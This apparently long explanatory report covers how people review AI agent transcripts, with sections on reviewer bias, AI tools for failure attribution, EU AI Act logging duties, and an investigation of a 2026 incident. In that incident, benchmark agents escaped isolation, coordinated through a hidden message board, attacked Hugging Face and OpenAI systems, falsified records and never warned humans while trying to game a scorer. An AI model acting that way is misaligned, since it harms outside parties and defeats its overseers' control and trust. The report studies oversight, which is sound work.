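Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If the reviewers had agreed on 43 justified and 43 unjustified dismissals and disagreed on the other 14, agreement would still be 86%, but kappa would be 0.72. Comparing kappa for a random sample with kappa for a batch of suspicious cases would therefore be misleading. The board should publish the whole table, which takes up little more space. None of these figures shows who was right, because reviewers can agree on a wrong verdict.

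### Slow motion and step-by-step playback

In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016) report four experiments with 1,610 people that used surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in professional football. Viewers who saw an action in slow motion tended to judge it as more intentional than those who saw it at normal speed, partly because slow motion made them feel the person had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, they felt this even when they knew how much time had really passed.

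In four more experiments, with 2,737 people, seeing footage both at regular speed and in slow motion reduced slow motion's effect on perceived intent but did not remove it, according to the abstract quoted by Bownds (2016) in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*. Prosecutors in one murder trial had argued that jurors who saw both speeds could not be biased, as WTTW News reports in *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*.

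Vision researchers responding to *Caruso, Burns & Converse (2016)* suggest another cause, which is that a slowed speed starts to look normal after a while. In their experiments this took about 30 seconds of viewing, so they advise courts to keep slow-motion clips short and avoid repeating them. Researchers who study refereeing still disagree about whether slow motion only helps referees reassess an incident or also misleads them. Viewers often think a slowed action lasted longer than it did.

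The visual explanation doesn't apply to a transcript, which has no picture to slow down, but reviewers might still feel that the agent had more time than it did. A board could spend an hour on six steps that took the agent eight seconds, and come away thinking that the agent had repeatedly passed up chances to escalate. Elapsed time is a poor measure of deliberation for software, though, so it is more useful to know what the agent retrieved and wrote between receiving the risk score and dismissing the alert.

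The risk is more direct when the log contains a human decision. If an analyst approved a dismissal four seconds after the request appeared, the board needs to remember, as it studies everything that was on the screen, that the analyst had only four seconds. Printing the elapsed time beside each step is easy, but the video experiments suggest that knowing the true duration won't fully correct the impression that the analyst had longer to decide.

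### Deference, fatigue and empty approval

People who check an AI system's work also tend to agree with it. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, but every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route.

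Attention also fades when a system is usually right. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after the autothrottle malfunctioned and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

All of these people were working live. Someone reading a log is not in an emergency and can look at the evidence twice. But a log reader also sees the AI's answer, often with a fluent explanation, before forming a view, and most of the transcripts will be sound. Deference and fatigue are therefore plausible risks in later review, but the bank can't estimate their size from the live studies. Gaube and colleagues cite other research in which overseers missed errors in AI outputs or added errors of their own.

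Hindsight makes reviewers harsher, and deference makes them more lenient. A board that reviews a dismissal because it led to laundering has a reason to find fault. When the same board reviews a randomly selected dismissal with no known result, it has little evidence to weigh against the agent's account. If it finds faults in 30% of the notorious cases and 2% of the random ones, some of that difference may come from the reviewers.

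Review can become a formality without anyone intending it. If 2% of dismissals are faulty, a reviewer who quickly approves all of them unread will still be right 98% of the time. EDPS adds that people may hesitate to overrule a system in case it later proves right. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers, who are blamed for ignoring the software if a tragedy follows and for obeying it if it discriminates. Sometimes reviewers lack the power to act on what they find. In 2020, an algorithm used by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

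### Hiding the outcome

The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) advises managers who review cases to consider what was known at the time. That is sensible, but Fischhoff's students tried something similar and mostly failed. It is better if reviewers never learn the outcome, and this remedy has the best evidence of any. The Dutch doctors who weren't told the outcome rated the abdominal-pain care almost as highly as those who knew that the patient had recovered.

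Hiding the outcome is harder for a bank than for an experimenter, because opening a review is itself a sign that something went wrong. The bank could:

1. choose reviewers who haven't heard about the case;
2. have someone outside the panel remove everything added after the dismissal, including later notes in the customer's profile;
3. mix the disputed alert with, say, nineteen similar ones;
4. have each reviewer record a finding and the reasons for it;
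5. reveal the outcome, and let reviewers change their findings only if they explain why.

The person preparing the files knows the outcome, and Fischhoff's results suggest that this will affect which facts seem relevant. That person should therefore remove only what came after the decision, rather than select extracts. Reviewers should also record their first impressions before they replay a run repeatedly. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, an article on training through simulated medical cases, warns that instructors who see a case many times find it harder to recall how it first looked.

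The board can also hide the agent's decision from the reviewer. Htin suggests that a sentencing system might have judges enter their reasoning before they see its risk score, and prompt them to reconcile the two if they differ. A bank reviewer could see the profile, the sanctions result and the risk score, choose an action, and only then learn what the agent did. This should reduce deference to the agent, though Htin reports no test of it. The method suits the question of whether dismissal was a reasonable choice, but a reviewer checking whether the agent followed the procedure has to read what the agent did.

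### Written criteria

Aiyer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that outcome bias weakened when people's attention was drawn to the decision-maker's intentions before they judged the decision. A review form could apply this by asking what the agent knew, what the procedure required and which log entries bear on each requirement before asking for a verdict. The form should also allow "undecidable" as a verdict, so that reviewers don't have to guess when a log field is missing.

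Fixed criteria also make disagreements easier to resolve. If A and B disagree about whether an analyst approved a dismissal, they can check the entry. But if the dispute is over whether an innocent explanation was "plausible", the form only helps them identify what they disagree about, and the bank may need to add examples or accept that reasonable people will disagree.

A form also makes reviewers less attentive to whatever it leaves out, as the Department of Veterans Affairs' checklist did with the content of its letters. Reviewers need space on the form to report problems that no question covers, and someone has to read what they write there.

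### Independent double review

Two reviewers working separately catch more faulty dismissals than one does. Suppose each catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 4% of sound dismissals, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Faulty dismissals flagged | Sound dismissals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 4% |
| Either of two reviewers | 91% | about 8% |
| Both reviewers | 49% | about 0.2% |

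The "either" rule is better for finding cases to examine more closely, while the "both" rule makes more sense before the bank disciplines somebody. A third reviewer can settle cases where the first two disagree, preferably without knowing how each of them voted.

Comparing two separate reviews also gives a rough estimate of how many faulty dismissals both reviewers missed. In the kappa example, A and B each flagged 13 dismissals and had 6 in common, so B found 46% of the ones A flagged. If B also found 46% of all faulty dismissals, there were about 28 in total (13 × 13 / 6). Together the reviewers flagged 20, so about 8 would remain undetected. This assumes that every flag was correct and that all faults are equally easy to see. Reviewers tend to miss the same subtle faults, which would make the real number of missed cases higher.

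The gains in the table shrink if the reviewers are not independent. Two reviewers who both know about the laundering, or who both trust the agent's explanation, will repeat each other's mistakes. The figures are also calculated, not measured in experiments. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers studying accountability for language models mostly argue for its mechanisms without measuring them, and that the governance literature does not measure how well oversight works.

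### Planted cases with known answers

The bank could measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding cases whose status it already knows to their ordinary queue. For example, it might copy a sound high-risk dismissal and make the copy faulty by deleting the approval. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 such cases, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 82%. The bank also needs to plant sound cases and measure how often the reviewer wrongly flags them, since a reviewer could catch every fault by flagging everything. It needs both rates to correct its estimate of how many decisions were faulty.

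Planted cases are the most direct way to test whether reviewers are approving decisions without reading them. The reviewer who approves everything unread, and is right 98% of the time, would catch none of the 50 planted cases. Planted cases may also help with fatigue, because reviewers who know that some cases are tests have a reason to keep looking. Htin similarly recommends that training for people who operate AI systems include simulated failures as well as normal operation.

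The results apply only to the kinds of fault that the bank thinks of planting. A missing approval is easy to create and fairly easy to spot, but a subtly poor judgement about a customer is hard to create and hard to spot, and experts may disagree on the right answer. The measured detection rate will be too high if reviewers can recognise the copies, perhaps from an odd date or a repeated name, or if the tests are so frequent that faults no longer seem rare. The bank also has to keep a separate list of planted cases, so that nobody counts them as real faults or acts against the customers in them.

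### When the outcome should count

Outcomes can carry real information, which is one objection to hiding them. Fischhoff himself points out that someone who has seen four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkas, is right to raise their estimate of the Gurkas' chances after the Gurkas win another.

The same reasoning applies to the bank. Suppose that 5% of dismissals are careless, and that laundering later comes to light after 10% of the careless ones and 1% of the careful ones. Among dismissals that led to laundering, the careless share is:

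(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

The laundering raises the probability that the alert was dismissed carelessly from 5% to 34%, so the bank is right to investigate that alert first. But about two-thirds of the dismissals that ended in laundering were careful.

Once reviewers have read a complete record, the outcome adds little, because they can see whether the agent made the required checks. Baron and Hershey's students had complete records, yet the outcome still changed their ratings. Real records have gaps, so the outcome may still be useful after reviewers have read them. It can prompt the board to ask for a missing file or check whether the customer's profile was accurate. It is much weaker evidence on a specific point, such as whether an analyst approved the dismissal, because laundering can also follow an approved dismissal.

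The board also needs to know outcomes for other parts of the review. It can't work out compensation without knowing what harm followed, or tell whether the alert procedure works without knowing how many launderers it lets through. If alerts the agent carefully dismissed keep turning out to involve laundering, the agent may have done exactly what the procedure required, and the procedure needs to change. Fischhoff considers it unfair and self-defeating to punish people for errors in a fallible system without repairing the system.

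## Records too large to read: AI tools and the Hugging Face investigation

Reviewers can read a few hundred short transcripts, but some agents run for days. A transcript of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 such transcripts would take more than thirty working years. Reviewers therefore give much of the reading to analysis agents, which makes the reviewers' findings dependent on those agents' accuracy.

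### What analysis agents do

An analysis agent could search all 9,000 of the bank's dismissals for runs where the bank's agent looked up a name other than the customer's. It could also sort the runs into categories, such as "skipped a check", and summarise a long run in a paragraph. It should cite the log entry behind each result so that a person can check it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, adds other uses, such as grouping similar incidents and flagging conclusions that contradict the recorded changes in a system. It keeps the AI's proposal separate from the finding that a person signs, and recommends the verdict "unresolved" when the evidence fits several causes. For a minor fault that the bank only wants to count, a tentative AI label may be enough. The guide also warns that a broken component or a permission error can make a correct action look faulty.

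Before relying on an analysis agent's labels, the board has to compare them with human labels for the same runs. The best of four automated judges in that work agreed with human categories, with a kappa of 0.76. As with human reviewers, the bank would need to run its own test before it could correct its estimated fault rate.

### Checking a run one step at a time

A model that reads a long run in one go can overlook errors in the middle, and the longest runs exceed the amount of text it can accept. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, describe a tool from their company, Deepchecks, that divides the work:

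1. The tool takes a trace, a log that stores each model call or tool call as a separate unit.
2. A language model scores each unit from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the output followed instructions, and gives its reasons. A unit fails if its score is below a set threshold.
3. By default, a larger part of the run fails if anything inside it fails, so a reviewer can follow a failure down to a particular step.
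4. Separate checks look across the whole run for problems that no single step reveals, such as pointless repetition or an incomplete answer.

In one example, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video but made them up. People had marked four problems in the run. The step checks found a badly formed tool call and the invented figures. The whole-run checks missed the badly formed call but found the invented figures, a poor search and repeated failed attempts.

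The default rule in step 3 can cause many false alarms. If the model wrongly fails 1% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, the rule will fail about 63% of sound 100-step runs. The tool can instead fail a run only when enough of its steps fail, but it would then miss a run that went wrong at a single step.

Madvil and colleagues tested the tool on TRAIL, a collection of 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. A flag counted as correct if it matched both the location and the type of a marked error.

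| Reader | Correct flags, research tasks | Correct flags, software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace (2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 inside the Deepchecks tool (2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The last two rows use the same model, so the improvement comes from the method. But the percentages measure only the share of flags that were correct, so a tool that flagged just ten of the 841 errors, all correctly, would score 100%. Deepchecks also tested its own tool and used a language model to translate the tool's verdicts into TRAIL's categories.

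Docent, made by the nonprofit Transluce, is another tool for analysing agents' behaviour. Transluce also publishes *Incident Investigations*, a series on agent activity visible on the public internet. Two of the October 2026 reports, both by volunteers, could not identify the model or its operator, which a custodian's own records would normally show.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A list of errors doesn't tell the board which one caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run *τ* with step *t* corrected, then:

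decisive step = the earliest *t* for which *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or 27 minutes per failure, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then tested three ways of using a model to find the mistake: giving it the whole log at once, showing it the log one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of failures but the right step in only 14.2%.

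*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead describes software that traces an error back through the run. It starts where the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer, and works backward through the steps whose information was used in later ones. It also looks for loops in which the agents made no progress. It then picks up to four candidate steps and uses a model to judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. The software doesn't rerun anything, so these judgments are untested.

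Some of the errors are due to missing records. Who&When stores each agent's outputs but not its inputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that developers could not reliably locate the fault from such logs in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They collected 220 failures with fuller records. An analysis agent found the decisive step in about 30% of these failures with the full record, but in only 17% without the inputs and details of the system's setup. When the agent could rerun the system from suspected steps, the figure rose to 33.3%.

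| Test | Did the AI reader know the task's correct answer? | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best original method | Average of both conditions | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, 58 logs from a hand-built system | No | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, 126 logs from automatically built systems | No | 50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | Yes | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record and reruns | Yes | 33.3% |
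| Chen and colleagues, full record and reruns | No | 27.6% |

Liao and colleagues claim the best results so far on Who&When. Random guessing would score 4.2% on the logs from the hand-built system and 19.1% on the other, easier set. On the hand-built system, their method beats the previous best by the equivalent of two logs out of 58, too few to establish a real difference. Even on the easier set, it names the wrong step half the time.

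A tool can save a person time even if it only points near the error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that its method named a step within five steps of the marked error, before or after it, in 72.8% of runs. In 50.2%, it named the marked step or one of the three before it, which matters more to someone trying to stop an error before it happens. Asking a model directly 40 times and taking the majority answer used slightly more tokens than this method and was right only 29.6% of the time.

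### Why a high score can mislead

On some benchmarks for locating an agent's mistake, a method can score well without reading the record. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. A rule that always named the last step matched the benchmark's labels 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the failed agents had given up while the task was still possible, so no single action had made failure certain, and the labels put the fault at the point where the agent gave up. Replaying the agents' changes to the database confirmed a step that made failure certain in only 66 of 596 failures. On those, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

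Naagarajan and Streif therefore want researchers to report how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. The methods they tested did no better than that rule on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems clearly beat it on other data. The bank has a similar problem, because an analysis agent that picked "dismissed the alert" as the faulty step might be right, but the board would learn nothing new from it.

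The right answer also depends on how researchers define the fault. Suppose the bank's agent searched for the wrong name, and an analyst whose job was to check the search approved the dismissal anyway. Zhang and colleagues would identify the search as the fault, because correcting it would have prevented the dismissal. The analyst could still have caught the mistake before approving the dismissal, so Chen and colleagues would identify the approval instead.

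People disagree about such cases too. When experts labelled Chen and colleagues' records independently, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible causes. It finds that models do well when researchers collect several answers from them and allow for more than one valid view. A board would learn more from a short list of possible causes, with the evidence for each, than from one confident answer.

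### Using AI flags to choose what people read

An analysis agent may not be able to tell which runs failed. Naagarajan and Streif measured how often a monitor rated a random failed run as more likely to have failed than a random successful one. Guessing would be right half the time. A fairly small language model called 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence scores ranked the pairs correctly only 43% of the time. Ranking by transcript length alone was right 64% of the time. A measure based on the agent's internal activity reached 79%, but a reviewer can use it only if someone recorded that activity.

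They conclude that such monitors should rank runs for people to review rather than replace human review, because most flags are false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of the bank's 9,000 dismissals are faulty, and an analysis agent flags 70% of those and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 126 faulty dismissals and 882 sound ones, so only one flag in eight is correct. The flags are still useful, because 1,008 dismissals picked at random would include only about 20 faulty ones.

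The board should require an exact quotation and an entry number with every flag. Ordinary software can check that the quotation appears in the log, and a person can then read the entries around it. This would expose invented evidence but not the 54 faulty dismissals the agent missed. To estimate how many it missed, people also have to read a random sample of the dismissals it did not flag.

### The Hugging Face investigation

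In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and agreed to answer seven questions:

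1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and whether the planned remedies were adequate.

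The investigators received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Most were fragments of files, and the investigators used software to piece the entries together into about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning text. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

The investigators searched this material with agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation but gave them free use of the model, worth about $400,000 in total, or roughly $300 per transcript. It also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and removed safety filters that had interfered with the analysis. The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI for both the records and the model they used to search them.

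The analysis agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each kind, they listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other analysis agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators themselves read many messages and some parts of the transcripts. The agents' reports came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had little time to review the results of some searches.

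### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators couldn't tell from these how many others existed, but they could compare the transcripts they had with the message board. Every message had an author, so a message that matched none of those transcripts suggested that a transcript was missing.

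The investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for their writers. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find who wrote only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then applied a simpler rule, selecting every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI supplied to the investigators. Some were already in the first set.

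Using the larger set, the investigators tried to trace another 100 messages. Their analysis agents found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and a likely author for six more, but no author for the last one. METR concludes that the agents in these transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. That estimate is reasonable, but one miss in 100 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 4.7% (one-sided 95% bound).

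The test also gives more weight to agents that wrote a lot. An agent that posted one message out of 63,000 would almost never appear in the sample, so good coverage of messages doesn't guarantee that nearly every agent is included. The test couldn't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. Many transcripts also lacked short stretches of activity, so METR estimates that the records captured only a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

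### Rebuilding missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators could not easily tell who had acted first. Some agents had seen the real time during a run, for example by asking the computer for the date. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and estimated the times in between by counting entries. If entry 100 occurred at 14:00 and entry 140 at 14:20, they would put entry 110 at 14:05.

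To check the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so these tests provide little evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions. In that sample, the fixed points were accurate to within seconds and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

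### How the account changed

| Visit | Records available | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries; later, 200 more transcripts and the full board | The full board arrived too late for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts | The investigators decoded files, estimated times and found that most of the activity was missing |
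| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | They could follow large joint projects and correct earlier misreadings |

OpenAI had planned only the first visit. The investigators noted in their drafts what was missing, and OpenAI invited them back to fill the gaps. In one misreading, they had taken the word "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project. On the third visit, they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually an agent that assigned work to many others. According to The Indian Express, Cotra said that they discovered how the agents organised themselves only on the last day.

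### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of HPIM, METR's name for a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. The agents had found another way to get the expected answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

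A record of actions alone would have shown the attack but not this mistaken belief. The evidence for that belief comes from the agents' reasoning text and messages, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. But many agents gave similar reasons while planning long tasks, which makes the text more persuasive than one agent's explanation of a single decision.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators searched for attempts to warn a person and found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered doing so, but none led to a warning. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts.

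An outside record supports one part of the timeline. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts agree.

### Errors by the analysis agents

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A first search for deception missed behaviour that a later, more specific search found.

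The analysis agents also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. One attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review it, that agent suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

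GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were using copies of one of the models they were investigating. They found no case of it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had lied and doubted they would have noticed. A model from another company would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its unredacted transcripts.

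METR believes that a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. Both claims are plausible, so the broad findings, which rest on many records, are probably more reliable than any single anecdote that an analysis agent selected and summarised.

The investigators could not run HPIM either, because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. They therefore could not test the finding about motive by rerunning the model under different conditions. For example, they could not tell new copies of HPIM that nobody would read their transcripts and see whether the copies still looked for ways to investigate the scorer.

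The message board's contents are also in some doubt. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but has said that agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it by the 19th. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but cannot rule it out. A digital fingerprint of the board stored elsewhere before the 19th could have shown whether the messages were changed.

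### Redactions, scope and OpenAI's own report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, but it agreed from the start that they could describe the general scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld the exact lengths of transcripts, some details of HPIM's training, and part of the method for estimating how much activity was missing.

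The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, because the investigators could have withheld this statement if they had objected to a redaction. But readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement about what was important.

The investigators say they accepted these terms because METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions and sharing more data when asked.

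Critics object mainly to the investigation's scope. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records dated from 7 July onwards. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told reporters that the investigation covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. His objection deserves some weight because his organisation's chief scientist was one of the three investigators.

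Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, sees no reason why AI companies couldn't let outsiders examine their systems, since outsiders can do so in the nuclear and aviation industries, where companies also have intellectual property to protect. Her comparison challenges the restrictions on access, but it doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong.

OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the same day. According to The Indian Express, it covers the full two months of the incident but in less depth. OpenAI supplied the records for both reports and drew partly on the outside investigation for its own, so the two do not independently confirm each other. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Their investigation therefore provides no outside check on the company's account of the break-in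 to OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

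## Who may review, with what access and powers

OpenAI's outside investigators needed the company's agreement on what to ask, what to read and what to publish. The bank's review board can read the bank's own transcripts without anyone's permission, but it can't make the model's supplier hand over anything the contract doesn't mention. A court could compel both companies to hand over records, but only after somebody sues.

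### Five kinds of reviewing body

These are the usual arrangements, though contracts and national laws vary.

| Body | Who sets the scope? | Who selects the records? | Can it compel disclosure? | Can it rerun the system? | Can it publish or order redress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal board | Management | The board, from what the company holds | Only inside the company | Yes, if the company still has the system | It can correct decisions but seldom publishes |
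| Contracted auditor | The contract | The auditor, from what the client supplies | No | If the contract allows it | It publishes if the client agrees and can't order redress |
| Invited investigator | An agreement with the company | Mostly the company | No | If the company allows it | It publishes after any agreed redactions and can't order redress |
| Regulator | The law, then the regulator | The regulator | Yes | If the law gives it access to the system | It can often publish and order corrections, but not always compensation |
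| Court | The parties' claims | The parties, with the judge settling disputes | Yes | Through experts, if the judge allows it | Both |

A regulator that can demand any record still has to know which ones to ask for. An internal review board knows which database holds the approvals and which manager set the risk threshold, but its members may work for that manager. An outside auditor is more independent, but a client who dislikes the findings can hire a different one the next year.

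A regulator can appoint the auditor itself. The EU adopted this approach in July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended its AI Act. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, may now appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor the companies it supervises.

### What the EU AI Act requires companies to record

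The AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that score loan applicants or sort job candidates. An agent that only screens payments for money laundering probably isn't in that category, so the Act may require better records of a refused loan than of a dismissed laundering alert.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system has become dangerous or changed substantially, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its day-to-day operation. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which events or fields must be logged.

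It does list minimum contents for one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Those logs must show:

- when each use started and ended;
- which reference database the system searched;
- the input that produced a match;
- who verified the result.

Credit and recruitment systems have no equivalent list. VDE, a German engineering association, reads Article 12 the same way, and the *Records guide* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, also treats biometric systems separately. A recruitment system's log could arguably satisfy Article 12 without naming the person who approved a rejection. VDE describes a draft European standard, EN 18229-1, that covers logging and could eventually make the duty more specific.

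Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system (the deployer) to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, places the same duty on the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name (the provider). The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial-services law requires.

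Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If an agent queried a database run by a third company, perhaps neither the provider nor the deployer would have to keep that company's record of the query.

### How EU authorities can obtain the records

Article 21 requires a provider to give an authority access to a high-risk system's logs on a reasoned request, but only if the provider controls them. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities but doesn't mention handing over logs.

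Article 74 gives the national authorities that enforce the Act full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used for training and testing, where they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and if other audits and tests have not settled the matter. For a bank's credit-scoring system, the authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor.

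The AI Office has wider powers over the companies assigned to it, including those that build both an AI system and the general-purpose model beneath it. It may:

- enter business premises, copy records and seal them during an inspection;
- ask staff for explanations and record the answers;
- order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it;
- order a company to keep any data needed to judge whether it complied;
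- fine a company that breaks the rules, and impose daily penalties on one that obstructs an investigation.

If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may not reconsider whether the investigation is necessary. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and name the company.

The AI Office can order access to a system, which could allow it to rerun a decision. Few outside reviewers can do this without the company's consent. But access to the system can't recover a deleted transcript. The AI Office has up to five years after an infringement to fine a company, while an employer could lawfully delete the log of a rejected job application after six months if that period suited the system's purpose.

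The rejected applicant also gains little directly from a fine, which goes into the EU's budget. The AI Office can order the company to comply with the Act, but its new powers do not allow it to award compensation.

### Incident reports and explanations

Under Article 73, a provider has to report a serious incident that its high-risk system may have caused. The report is due within 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

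The provider then investigates its own system. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities before making the change. That gives them a chance to copy the system first, though Article 73 doesn't require them to.

The European Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on reporting serious AI incidents. It published a draft for consultation on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the draft didn't address the similar duty that Article 55 places on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

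People affected by a decision have a narrower right than oversight bodies do. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone who considers that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain it. The decision must be based on a high-risk system's output and have legal or similarly serious effects. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't require it to hand over the log, rerun the case or change the result.

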